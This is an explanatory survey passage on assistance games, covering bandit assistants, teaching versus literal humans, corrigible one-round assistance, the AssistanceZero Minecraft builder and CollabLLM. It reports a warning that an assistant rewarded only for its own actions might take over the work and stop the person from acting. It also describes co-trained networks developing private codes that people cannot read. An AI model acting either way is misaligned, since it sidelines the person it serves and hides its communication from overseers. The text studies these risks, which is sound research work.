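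Before learners settle, their choices reflect their current beliefs about the arms, which may be wrong. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to recover how much better the learner currently thinks one arm is than another. Their method needs estimates of the probability of each choice. It works only while the learner is still exploring, because many different beliefs could lead someone to pick the same arm nearly every time. An assistant has the same problem with a person who has settled too early, but it can pull another arm and see whether the person's suggestions change.

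### Results in simulation

Chan and colleagues trained a separate network for each of five simulated learners and measured average regret over 100,000 games.

- The *ε-greedy* learner suggests the arm with the best average so far 90 percent of the time and a random arm otherwise.
- The win-stay-lose-shift learner follows the rule above.
- The *Thompson sampling* learner keeps a posterior for each arm's payout rate, draws one value from each, and suggests the arm with the highest draw.
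- The *upper credible limit* learner favours arms it is uncertain about and adds some noise. Other researchers had proposed this rule as a model of human play.
- The *Gittins index* learner follows the near-optimal method mentioned in the previous section.

A sixth simulated person, the "noisy expert", knows θ and errs at random 10 percent of the time.

Assistance reduced regret for every learner except the Gittins learner, which had little room to improve. Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most, and its regret with assistance was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing alone. A person with no lasting memory and a network with no access to rewards therefore came close to expert play together. In a sample game, the network's pulls were almost identical to those of the Gittins index. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training.

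They also tested the prediction about information. They measured how much the first five suggestions revealed about the best arm for various learners, including more and less random versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. The correlation between the information revealed and assisted regret was −0.82, so learners who revealed more tended to be easier to help. Less random versions of the same strategy also tended to be easier to help. Most of the data points are variants of two strategies, so the correlation is weaker evidence about learners in general than its size suggests.

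In another version of the game, the assistant moves first and either pulls an arm or hands the turn to the person. It sees the person's choice only when it gives up a turn, so its moves show when it is observing. The trained networks first pulled the arms about equally often, to let the person experience each one. They then let the person choose for several rounds, and finally pulled the arm that those choices suggested was best. Chan and colleagues call the three phases explore, observe and exploit. A network trained with the noisy expert skipped the first phase, since an expert has nothing to learn from it. This pattern comes only from this version of the game. In the main version, the assistant sees a suggestion every round, so it has no reason to set turns aside for observing.

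Win-stay-lose-shift is also less appealing when the assistant moves first. The assistant can see how the person reacted to an arm only by letting them choose the next pull, so each signal that an arm has failed uses up a pull on a different arm.

### When the simulated human is the wrong one

In practice, designers don't know how a user learns, so Chan and colleagues tested each trained network with every simulated person. The table shows how much the total reward over 50 rounds changed compared with the same person playing alone.

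| Person in the test | Trained with ε-greedy | Trained with win-stay-lose-shift | Trained with Thompson | Trained with upper credible limit | Trained with Gittins | Trained with noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
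| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisy expert | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

Assuming that the person already knows what they want was usually harmful. The network trained with the noisy expert left four of the five learners worse off than if they had played alone, and the ε-greedy learner lost almost four points. A wrong model of learning was generally less harmful than none, but could still do harm. Only the network trained with the ε-greedy learner helped that learner. That network also helped the other three learners who had room to improve, so some skill at assisting carried over to learners it had not trained with, though it is hard to predict when this will happen.

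The table also contains evidence that training missed the best policies. A network that pulled every suggested arm would score 0 in every row, yet the network trained with the Gittins learner scored −0.71 with that same learner. In three rows (Thompson, upper credible limit and Gittins), a network trained with a different learner did better than the one trained with that row's learner. Chance might explain the first two differences, which are small, but the Gittins difference is 0.43.

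Chan and colleagues separately measured how a wrong assumption about the person's strategy distorts beliefs about θ. After five suggestions, they sampled from the posterior using the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, a standard method for this, and recorded the logarithm of the probability density at the true θ. The prior scores 0. When they assumed the correct strategy, the score was 0.95 for win-stay-lose-shift and 0.49 for ε-greedy, but only 0.02 for Thompson sampling. When they assumed the person was a noisy expert, the score fell for every learner and was below zero for three of them, so for those three the estimate was worse after the five suggestions than before any evidence.

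These posteriors came from the sampling program, which had a formula for the person's strategy. Nobody read them from the trained network, so they are not evidence that the network contains a posterior.

Even a correct model of a person's bias may not help. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated someone who overweights losses and small probabilities. Their assistant saw which type of reward each pull of an arm produced but not what it was worth to the person. The assistant was given the exact form of the bias. It fitted values that would explain the person's choices, then removed the bias. When the riskier arm was better, the average return rose from 81.98 to 84.12, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the safer arm was better, the return fell from 161.41 to 159.18, because the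 person's caution had been an advantage there.

### The first author's second thoughts

In a 2026 retrospective, the slot-machine paper's first author called it "pretty okay but not brilliant". The author still considers Proposition 4 the main contribution, because it shows that an assistant that ignores a person's learning can prevent it. The paper calls it surprising that an informative person can be easier to help than a skilled one, but the author now finds this obvious.

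The most serious criticism is that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. Only the players' knowledge changes, and all the people are short programs. The author would have preferred fewer theorems and an application to real human data, even in a toy problem. It is also unclear how to build a model of human learning into a practical system. The paper avoids this question by using reinforcement learning to find the policy. The author knows of almost no work in AI safety that has built on the paper.

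In the retrospective, the author also regrets that the paper doesn't establish whether the trained networks were optimal. The author had run an exact-style planning program for hours on some of the environments and confirmed the networks' policies, but the paper omits most of these checks. In the earlier thesis, Chan calculated that the best possible player of the 15-round game, who can see the rewards, collects 10.25 on average. Assistance raised one fairly strong learner from 10.17 to 10.25, so that team can't have been far from optimal. It raised win-stay-lose-shift from 8.48 to 9.94. But the assistant in the thesis's game has to give up a turn to see the person's choice, so 10.25 may be out of reach for the win-stay-lose-shift team, and we can't tell from this benchmark how much of the gap is due to training.

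### Guarantees for repeated games

The trained networks come with no guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a different game, described earlier, in which θ may change between rounds and the assistant sees each reward. In that game, the two players have to learn how to coordinate, because the person's actions have no agreed meaning at first.

The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one that maps each preference to a human action and one that maps each human action to a response. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players that earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the benchmark's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of human actions stand for assistant policies, the shortfall grows roughly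 as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. To see why, suppose the person has k possible signals and each assistant action satisfies some set of preferences. The assistant can assign one action to each signal, so the pair must find the k actions that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum is NP-hard.

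The guarantees also require that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the players do. Suppose there are three possible preferences and only two signals, and an opponent picks each preference after studying the players' past behaviour. The opponent can always pick one that the pair will get right at most half the time, while the best fixed pair in hindsight is right at least two thirds of the time. The players then fall behind that fixed pair by at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play.

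These results don't settle whether an assistant can help someone who is still learning what they want. The person in this game always knows their current preference, and this game's assistant learns from rewards that the slot-machine assistant never sees. The guarantees also hold only if the person follows the algorithm designed for them.

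## What changes when the person acts to inform the agent?

In most of the examples so far, the person acts as they would if no assistant were watching. Someone who knows about the assistant may instead choose an action partly for what it reveals, such as holding up the tea tin before filling the kettle. The assistant can then learn much more about θ, provided it interprets the action as the person intended.

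### Why an expert's demonstration can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem using a game in which a person and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

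A person who maximises immediate reward makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, the assistant's average estimate of θ is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. If θ is 0.51, that is a mistake, because 90 paperclips are worth 45.9, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples are worth 50. The person could have prevented it by making one paperclip and one staple, which would have reduced the immediate reward by only 0.02. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At the upper limit, the total from one of each (1 + 50 = 51) equals the total from two paperclips (2θ + 90θ = 92θ).

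In 2016, the same researchers tested teaching in a navigation task on a grid. Each square's reward depends on how close it is to certain known locations, and θ lists how good or bad each location is. A simulated person steers a robot for the first half of the episode, then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. An expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. In the published example, the teaching path visits both areas of high reward, so the robot can use the second area if it starts nearby.

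To find a teaching path τ, the program maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) measures how much the path visits the area around each location, so the first term is the reward along the path. The vector φ_θ is the average φ that the robot's model predicts for someone with the true θ. The second term therefore penalises paths that would suggest a different θ, and η sets how much reward the person gives up to avoid this. Over 500 random values of θ, with either three or ten locations, teaching led to lower regret and more accurate reward estimates than expert demonstration. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot made inferences, which a real person would not.

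### Teaching, and interpreting behaviour as teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, separate the person's behaviour from the assistant's assumption about it. A *literal* person simply pursues the reward, and a literal assistant infers θ assuming that the person does so. A *teaching* (or pedagogic) person chooses actions that would lead a literal assistant to the right θ. A *pragmatic* assistant infers θ assuming that the person is teaching.

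In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a teaching person always takes the grass. Suppose both rules are equally likely beforehand and the person takes the pavement. The literal assistant's probability that grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds, while the pragmatic assistant's rises to 1. The pragmatic assistant learns more if the person is teaching, but if a literal person happens to take the pavement when grass is allowed, it wrongly becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

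People change their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments first published in 2016. The paper models a teacher as choosing a path with probability proportional to P(θ | path)^α, where P(θ | path) is a literal observer's posterior and α sets how strongly the teacher favours clear paths. In the first experiment, 59 people walked to one of three goals on a grid, either for their own reward or to show a partner which goal was right. For two of the goals, some routes pointed to the goal more clearly than others. Out of three rounds per goal, people who were showing took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people acting for their own reward.

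In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted two points. People who were showing made detours over the safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes the person is just doing the task, recovered the rewards better from the showing paths. Teaching can therefore help even an assistant that is not designed to account for it.

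### Two networks that learn to inform each other

In early experiments with small grids and networks, published in 2019, Woodward and colleagues programmed neither the teaching nor its interpretation. Only the principal knew the target, which was the kind of object to collect. Each player was a recurrent *Q-network*, which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next step.

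In the first experiment, the players had ten steps to collect objects on a five-by-five grid. Each object of the target shape added 1 to the reward, and each object of the other shape subtracted 1. The second version (1B) also subtracted 0.4 each time the principal moved. The table gives the average joint reward on layouts that the networks had not seen in training.

| Assistant | 1A: principal moves freely | 1B: principal pays to move |
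|---|---|---|
| Told the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Not told | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Not told, and without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| No assistant | 4.0 | 1.2 |

In 1B, the assistant, which wasn't told the target, contributed 3.2 of the 3.6 points. Once the principal had given the necessary information, it mostly left the task to the assistant. In some episodes, the assistant could identify the target because the principal did not move. In 1A, the assistant without memory moved on 80 percent of steps but never collected anything.

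The second experiment let each player see only one square in every direction and placed the objects around the edge. The assistant now had to stay close to the principal to learn anything. It followed the principal until a move revealed the target, then left to collect objects by itself. The pair earned 4.7, of which the assistant contributed 1.9.

In the third experiment there was a single object, and in half of the tasks the assistant could see whether it was worth collecting. The principal received a penalty of 0.1 for moving, which discouraged it from giving information that the assistant might already have. The networks developed a form of question and answer. An uninformed assistant moved into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting. All eight possible tasks appeared in training,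 so the experiment doesn't show that the exchange generalises.

The fourth experiment used images of lemons and plums and replaced the principal with real people. Ten participants, who knew that the assistant had to learn the right fruit from them, each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a statistically significant gain, while pairs of networks trained together averaged 4.6. In 12 percent of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average with the assistant was 4.7, about the same as for the trained pairs, so the shortfall came mainly from the assistant misreading people rather than getting in their way.

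### Private codes

Training two networks together rewards any code that both of them use, whether or not a person would understand it. Suppose the kitchen assistant and a simulated human train together, and reaching for a container doesn't reduce the reward. A pair that uses reaching for tea to mean "coffee" and reaching for coffee to mean "tea" earns the same joint return J as a pair that uses the obvious meanings, so training doesn't favour either code.

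On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a person who moves around a maze while a robot watches, where only the robot's later performance matters. The person could ignore the maze and use their moves as symbols. Even with three squares, moving left or right can spell out any message in binary, including a complete description of θ. But if the robot decodes the moves differently than the person intended, there is no limit to how badly it can do, and a small change in some codes would make it pursue the opposite of what the person wants. Designers then face a "preference specification specification problem" instead of the problem of specifying preferences. A robot that imitates what the person does in the maze learns less, but this approach is more robust because it relies only on people roughly doing what they want. The win-stay-lose-shift player's suggestions involve a similar trade-off,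 since they are highly informative only to an assistant that knows the player's rule.

Woodward and colleagues tried to avoid private codes by letting the networks only move around and watch each other, with no separate communication channel. They hoped this would produce behaviour people could understand, and the gain with human players suggests that it partly worked. But movement can also carry an arbitrary code, as in Hadfield-Menell's maze, and the networks developed habits of this kind. In the second experiment, they tended to make the same first move in every game, in a direction that differed between training runs. In the third, an assistant that came into view late in the episode got no response. Woodward and colleagues acknowledge that the players had adapted too closely to each other, and suggest training each assistant with a population of partners.

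Researchers have found the same problem in *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating with a partner one has never trained with. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) cites the card game Hanabi, in which policies that score well together fail with partners trained separately. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes two main remedies: varied populations of partners and methods that exploit symmetry. *Other-play*, a method of the second kind, randomly swaps equivalent features of the game for one partner during training. If left and right are interchangeable, a code in which "left" means lemons will often fail under these swaps, so training discourages it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that this can leave the players with no signal, and proposes a method that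 lets them coordinate through what each is paying attention to.

People can also agree on a code in words. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play games. When the models were given a plain-language description of the conventions that human Hanabi players use, their programs played better with an unfamiliar bot than earlier methods did. Such a description removes some of the guesswork, but only where people already have conventions that someone can write down.

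### What happens when the assumptions don't match

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a mismatch hurts performance in a simulated cooking task. A person and an assistant add ingredients to a dish, but only the person knows which dish they are making. In a version where the dish is either a sandwich or soup, the assistant starts by preparing meat. A literal person then often picks an ingredient that both dishes need. A teaching person adds tomatoes if the dish is soup and waits if it is a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn if the person were cooking alone, but here it lets the assistant rule out soup.

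Malik and colleagues' program finds such policies by working backwards from the end of the game. At each step, it already has the assistant's planned response to every human action, so it can calculate the best action for each dish the person might want, without searching through every rule that assigns actions to dishes. With four actions and four dishes, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules. In a version with two ingredients and six dishes, the program took 0.3 seconds, while the standard method ran out of memory at four dishes.

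They then paired different people with different assistants in a game with three ingredients and four dishes. "Noisy" people follow the Boltzmann model. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish.

| Person's actual behaviour | Assistant assumes teaching | Assistant assumes noisy teaching | Assistant assumes literal | Assistant assumes noisy literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
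| Noisy teaching | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Literal | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Noisy literal | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Success depended more on the person's behaviour than on what the assistant assumed about it. Teaching succeeded at least 96 percent of the time with three of the four assistants, while literal behaviour never succeeded more than 74 percent of the time. Mismatches still lowered the success rate, by 25 percentage points when a teaching person had an assistant that assumed noisy literal behaviour, and by 12 points when a noisy literal person had one that assumed perfect teaching. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the literal person did slightly better with an assistant that assumed teaching than with the matching one, which could not happen if the matching assistant were an exact best response and the averages had no sampling error.

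Milli and Dragan prove that one mismatch is always at least as bad as the other. For any game with a shared reward, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. teaching person, pragmatic assistant
2. teaching person, literal assistant
3. literal person, literal assistant
4. literal person, pragmatic assistant.

The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a person who teaches, so a teaching person does at least as well with it as with a literal assistant. With a literal assistant, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal person, because teaching by definition does not lower the reward there. A literal person does at least as well with a literal assistant as with a pragmatic one, because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal person. So if designers don't know whether people will teach, the literal assistant is the safer choice, because its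 worst result is at least as good as the pragmatic assistant's.

Milli and Dragan tested both assistants on the human paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal assistant identified the rewards slightly more often than the pragmatic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the people asked to teach. In simulation, this mix of behaviour lowered the pragmatic assistant's accuracy to 90 percent and hardly affected the literal assistant's, but the drop was too small to explain the result with real people.

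Making the model of the person more accurate did not help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict the person's actions better and still be worse for inferring θ, because inference depends on how much more likely an action is under one θ than under another. A model can get these ratios wrong while predicting most actions well.

A pilot study by Malik and colleagues suggests the opposite. Twelve people, mostly with technical backgrounds, cooked with both kinds of assistant and knew which one interpreted their actions as teaching. The pragmatic assistant did clearly better when there were five possible dishes, but not when there were fewer, and ten of the twelve preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both. The study is too small to settle the disagreement, and its games lasted only two steps, which may have made teaching unusually easy.

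### Teaching in one round

Even when both players reason about teaching, they may not arrive at the same code. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes that several pairings of human actions and interpretations may be stable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from July 2026, gives conditions under which a single round of reasoning selects an optimal code. The reasoning starts from a literal person and the literal assistant that responds to them. The next step is to calculate how a teaching person would act with that assistant, and the last is to calculate how a pragmatic assistant should respond to the teaching person.

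The paper's example is a block-building game that starts with two stacked blocks. The person adds one block, then the assistant adds another. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The reward is 1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one.

Suppose the assistant initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the person places a block at the side. A literal person who wants the wide shape always does this, and one who wants the tall shape does it half the time. The probability of wide rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so the literal assistant builds the tall shape. Placing the block on top wouldn't help, because the wide shape has no block there. Whenever the initial probability of wide is below one third, a person who wants it cannot get it. Choosing more carefully doesn't help either,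 because the side is a good first move for both shapes. The paper calls this limit an *inference ceiling*.

A person who is teaching can break the tie. Suppose the literal assistant sometimes errs, choosing its response by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Someone who wants the tall shape then expects 1.32 points from starting at the side and 1.76 from starting on top, because a block on top leaves no doubt about the goal, so they should always start on top. Only people who want the wide shape will then start at the side, so the pragmatic assistant can be certain of the goal after one move. This code is less arbitrary than one that two networks might invent, because it is based on what a literal person would do.

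The guarantee covers *action-separable* games, in which each goal has teaching actions that no other goal shares, and using them never lowers the reward that a fully informed pair could earn. If both conditions hold, the resulting policies are an optimal pair for the whole game, since no pair can do better than one in which the assistant knew the goal from the start. Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

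These conditions are hard to meet. There must be at least as many distinguishable human actions as goals, so one move could not separate the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans in the Minecraft game. The proof also assumes perfectly rational players in the limit. The person's incentive to teach can become tiny, too. If the literal assistant in the block example chose with β = 10 instead of 1, starting on top would be worth only about 0.0025 points more than starting at the side, a difference few people would notice. The tests had no human participants and consisted of calculating the assistant's beliefs in this two-goal game for many starting probabilities and levels of rationality.

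The paper answers Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. It calls such an assistant *corrigible* because the person can correct its initial belief. In the block game, someone who knows the code can get either shape, whatever the assistant believed at first, but someone who doesn't know it may do worse than with a literal assistant. If the initial probability of the wide shape is 0.2, a teaching person and a pragmatic assistant average 2 points, while a literal assistant averages 1.6 with either kind of person. A literal person with a pragmatic assistant averages only 1.2, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and the assistant misreads them. The case for the pragmatic assistant therefore depends on whether people learn the code after a few such mistakes, which the paper doesn't test.

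## Does the method work in large tasks and with language models?

The trained assistants described so far only had to tell apart two fruits, a few dishes or four slot-machine arms. With so few goals, a network can learn a separate response to each. That is impossible in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, which has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in this game, but a method that also trained the network to predict the goal produced an assistant that real people found useful. Language models can ask questions, which the Minecraft assistant can't, and some have learned to do so from reward alone.

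### The building game

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, the person and the assistant can each do nothing, move, place a block or break one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions across all locations and block types, though most are unavailable at any given moment. The blueprints that serve as θ come from houses that people designed in Minecraft, and the researchers tested the assistant on houses that were not used in training.

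Let d(s, θ) be the fewest blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the blueprint. The reward at each step is the amount by which d falls, so a correct change earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. Some help requires very little knowledge of θ. For instance, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it. Adding decorations requires much more specific information.

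### Why training on reward alone failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first used PPO, the method that had worked for the slot machine. The simulated human was a network that imitated recorded players. It didn't change during training, so it and the agent couldn't develop a private code. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes with test houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
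|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO could easily build a house when it was shown the blueprint, so the difficulty was working out the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues believe that the reward was too noisy for the network to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time. The shared reward also counts the person's moves, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. Sensible guesses about the blueprint are sometimes wrong and lose reward, and episodes can last up to 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that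 placing and breaking blocks tends to lose reward, so the network learns to build almost nothing. The kitchen assistant that learns to abstain has the same problem.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes some of the noise but changes the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by doing the work itself and preventing the person from acting. Whenever the assistant placed a block where the house should have one, the extra training on block types pushed the network towards the correct type. The correct type comes from the true blueprint, so reward alone did not produce even the 7.2 percent.

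PPO did slightly better without memory, even though the best policy depends on the history. Laidlaw and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. A likely reason is that the input already contains much of the history. For each location, the network sees which player last placed or broke a block there, so the half-built house records many of the person's choices. A network without memory can use this record, and it has less to learn than one with memory. Chance may also play a part, since the paper's longer list of PPO runs includes one that built 0.0 percent with apparently the same settings as the 3.5 percent run.

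The house is an incomplete record, however. If the person breaks one of the assistant's blocks, for example, the grid no longer shows the block's type. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the memory from their more successful method, AssistanceZero, its share fell from 25.2 percent to −0.6 percent, so it did slightly more harm than good. Memory was therefore valuable, but PPO didn't learn to use it.

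### Adding a goal predictor and a search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules, which determine the result of every move. In an assistance game, it would know neither the person's next action nor θ, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. Its network reads the history and has four outputs, or *heads*:

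- The *policy head* gives probabilities for the assistant's next action.
- The *value head* estimates the total future reward.
- The *θ head* gives the probability of each block type at each location.
- The *human-action head* gives probabilities for the person's next action.

Before each move in training, the program simulates 100 possible continuations, as follows.

1. It chooses an assistant action, favouring those with high estimated value and those that the policy head recommends but the search has rarely tried.
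2. It draws a human action from the human-action head and works out the resulting state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the θ head's predictions: R̂ = Σ_θ p̂(θ | h′) R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where h′ is the history after both actions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new history, uses the value head to estimate the reward from there on, and updates its estimates for the actions that led there.

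The program then tends to pick the action that it tried most often.

The sum in step 3 has about 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, but the reward for changing a block depends only on what belongs at that location, so the agent can calculate the expected reward from that location's probabilities alone. If the θ head gives stone a probability of 0.7 and air 0.3, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The θ head's output is less than a full posterior, because separate probabilities for each location can't express a belief such as "the whole wall is either stone or wood".

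The search also uses the fact, from the derivation of the posterior, that the assistant's own actions give no information about θ. It estimates the reward for the assistant's action from the prediction made before the person moves, and the reward for the person's action from the prediction made afterwards. This estimate has the same average as the one in step 3 but is less noisy.

Training minimises the average over time steps of

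λ₁ D(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p̂(θ | h) + λ₄ D(p̂ ‖ p̂_old) − λ₅ log p̂(a^H | h).

D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, G is the discounted reward that followed, and the λs are weights. Training moves the policy head towards the actions that the search preferred and the value head towards G. The two logarithms penalise the network for giving a low probability to the true blueprint or to the person's next action. The λ₄ term keeps the θ head close to its earlier predictions, because the head otherwise fits the most recent houses too closely. Without this term, the assistant's share fell from 25.2 to 18.1 percent.

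### Did predicting θ make the difference?

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200, and the pair completed more of the house. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search during the test. In that case the policy head chooses actions directly from the history, and nothing uses the θ head's output. The two heads share most of the network's layers, so learning to predict θ may have shaped the information available to the policy head. But the assistant no longer calculates probabilities for θ and then acts on them. (Whether having a θ head amounts to knowing the objective is a separate question, discussed later.)

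The PPO experiments show that training a network to predict θ is not enough. Laidlaw and colleagues also gave PPO a θ head, trained on the true blueprint in the same way. The best of the 16 such versions they list built only 2.8 percent of the house. Adding the θ head to the most successful PPO assistant lowered its share from 7.2 to 2.8 percent. The search probably matters because it turns predictions into a better training signal. The policy head learns from an average over possible blueprints and human moves, rather than from whether one guess happened to be right.

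The comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of θ, though. AssistanceZero also predicts human actions and trains repeatedly on stored episodes. According to the listed settings, it trained on about 8.2 million steps of play, compared with 4.9 million for PPO, and simulated 100 continuations at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report a more informative experiment, which would keep the search but have the network predict rewards directly, without ever using the blueprint as a target.

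PPO's failure also doesn't show that implicit inference is impossible in a game of this size. The policy head reached 27.3 percent without search, so a network of this kind can represent a much better policy than the one PPO found. Duan and colleagues also found, on the slot machine with 50 arms, that the network could represent a better policy than reinforcement learning produced.

### Choosing the simulated human

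An assistant that suits one simulated human may not suit real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. Those trained to maximise reward predicted people's moves poorly and built too fast. Networks that imitated recorded players predicted moves best but built too slowly, because their small mistakes accumulated. After 20 minutes, the network that predicted moves best had finished 71 percent of a house, while real people had finished 95 percent.

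The researchers settled on *piKL*, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those to which the imitation network assigns a high probability. One setting controls the balance between reward and imitation. The version they chose predicted people's moves almost as well as pure imitation did (for people building alone, its cross-entropy was 1.98, compared with 1.89) and finished 91 percent of a house in 20 minutes.

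They then trained an assistant with each simulated human and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL humans generally did best, and those trained with reward-maximising humans did worst. In the slot-machine experiments, it was also usually harmful to assume that the person was an expert.

The recordings also conflict with the formal definition of the game, in which the person's choices depend only on the current state and θ. Networks trained to imitate people predicted their choices better with memory (1.89) than without it (2.13). Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory lets one network represent people with different levels of skill. An assistant trained with such a network may have to infer a person's skill as well as their goal.

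### Tests with real people

For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant roughly the way companies first train chatbots. It learned to predict the moves of simulated builders without seeing their blueprints, and then to imitate a human expert who had helped other players. When helping the piKL human, this assistant built 2.9 percent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26.0 percent.

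Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two trained assistants, and with the human expert. The order of these four builds varied, and participants weren't told which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant's 1.7, and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

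The assistant's response to corrections particularly impressed participants. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others. Correcting one block gives evidence about θ that applies to other blocks too, since a wall that is too high in one place is probably too high everywhere.

The study supports the claim that the assistant helps people, but its comparison with imitation is weaker. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recorded episodes of the expert, so its results may greatly understate what imitation could achieve. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step in training chatbots. They explain that people would have to judge single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

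### Language models that learn to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest how to turn a conversation into an assistance game. The messages are the actions, and θ is a description of the task. One language model plays the person, and another, which can see θ, judges the result. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to help with writing, programming and mathematics. The model sees only the conversation. A second language model plays the user and is given the goal, such as the article the conversation should produce. To score a reply, the training program simulates the next few turns and rates the whole conversation. The rating combines the quality of the final result with a penalty for length and a third model's score for interactivity.

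Looking ahead in this way can make a clarifying question score higher than an answer. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text into words but doesn't state all the requirements. If only the immediate result counts, an incorrect program and a clarifying question both score zero. If the next two or three turns also count, the question scores much higher because the user's reply leads to a correct program.

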